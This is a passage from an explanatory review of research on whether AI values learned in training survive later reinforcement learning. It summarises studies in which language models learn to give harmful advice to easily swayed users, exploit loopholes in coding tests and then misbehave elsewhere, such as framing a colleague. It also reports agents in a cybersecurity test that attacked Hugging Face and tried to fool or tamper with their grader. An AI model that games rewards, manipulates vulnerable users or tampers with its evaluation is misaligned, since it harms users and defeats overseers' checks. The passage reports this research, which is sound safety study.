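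The models then went through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. On the three topics reported in detail, the probabilities moved by at most 0.27, and usually by much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in standard datasets tended to express nearly the same opinions, so training on them did little to change the models' opinions. When they built a dataset whose paired answers expressed different values, preference optimisation could change the models' values. The small changes with standard data are therefore weak evidence that the values learned earlier were hard to reverse.

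### When breaking a rule pays

A stronger test rewards a model for doing what its safety training discouraged. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports such a test on 11 language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Simulated users asked for advice, and another language model predicted how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users could be won over by bad advice, such as encouragement to start smoking, while the others preferred sensible answers. Each model trained on 600 requests in each of three settings, with three repetitions. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated the easily swayed users than the others.

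Larger models were much less harmful when they played a life coach, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. But they were more harmful when they gave advice as a general assistant (+0.81) and when the incentive was to echo users' political views (+0.72). The life-coach prompt stated the user's vulnerability, while in the other two settings the model had to infer it from the way the user wrote, which larger models may do better. So neither size nor earlier safety training offers the same protection in every setting.

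The study also points to a protection that the counting model leaves out. The counting agent learns which action the environment rewards even when it takes the other one. The language models learned only from their own answers, so a model that hardly ever gives harmful advice has little chance to discover that such advice is rewarded. Eshuijs and colleagues found that training on answers from elsewhere bypassed this protection. A lack of exploration therefore helps preserve good behavior here, although it kept the Q-learning agent from discovering that exercise was good for it.

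### Reward hacking that spreads

Rewarding a model for breaking one rule can also affect its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Anthropic had not released the models or full training details, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

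Two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models trained on programming problems whose automatic tests had three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most training settings. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. Only the Olmo models then learned to use the loopholes.

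The effect on other behaviour was uneven. In the four Olmo runs with invented documents, between 5.7% and 12.8% of answers were misaligned overall. Most of the increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. The larger Olmo model clearly did worse than a version with the same training but no loopholes. The smaller model had the highest rates, but the comparison was less clear because its version without loopholes had also become slightly worse. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and its misalignment rate fell.

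In two of the four models, training on the invented documents alone raised the misalignment rate before any cheating occurred, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Golechha and colleagues conclude that they could consistently produce reward hacking but not its spread to other behaviour.

Related experiments fine-tuned models on examples instead of training them with rewards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking and found some misaligned behaviour compared with a version that hadn't learned to hack. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied how training on insecure code weakens a model's alignment in unrelated areas. An agent that keeps separate counts for each situation can't produce such effects. Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that averages its experience over situations it treats as similar. If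 a model did this and treated cheating on a test as similar to framing a colleague, it could carry a lesson from one to the other. Nobody has shown that language models work this way. Brennan and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would vary how much human feedback a language model gets before it enters a sandbox.

### Who decides what to reward

All of the model's favourable results depend on the environment rewarding the conduct people actually want. The counting agent converges on whatever earns rewards. If most of its users behaved like the ones who wanted an excuse to smoke, it would learn to give them one, and this habit would become harder to reverse with more experience. The rewards reflect the judgements of the people who give them, and those people may disagree with each other or with the people the agent affects. An assistant may also change what its users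 want, as the trainer did with Diana.

The model also assumes that the agent can't influence the rewards. An agent that can, like Metoyer's agents with their reset action, could keep earning rewards after it stopped behaving as anyone wanted. Brennan and colleagues describe an incident from the summer of 2026 in which about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues say that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired this behaviour.
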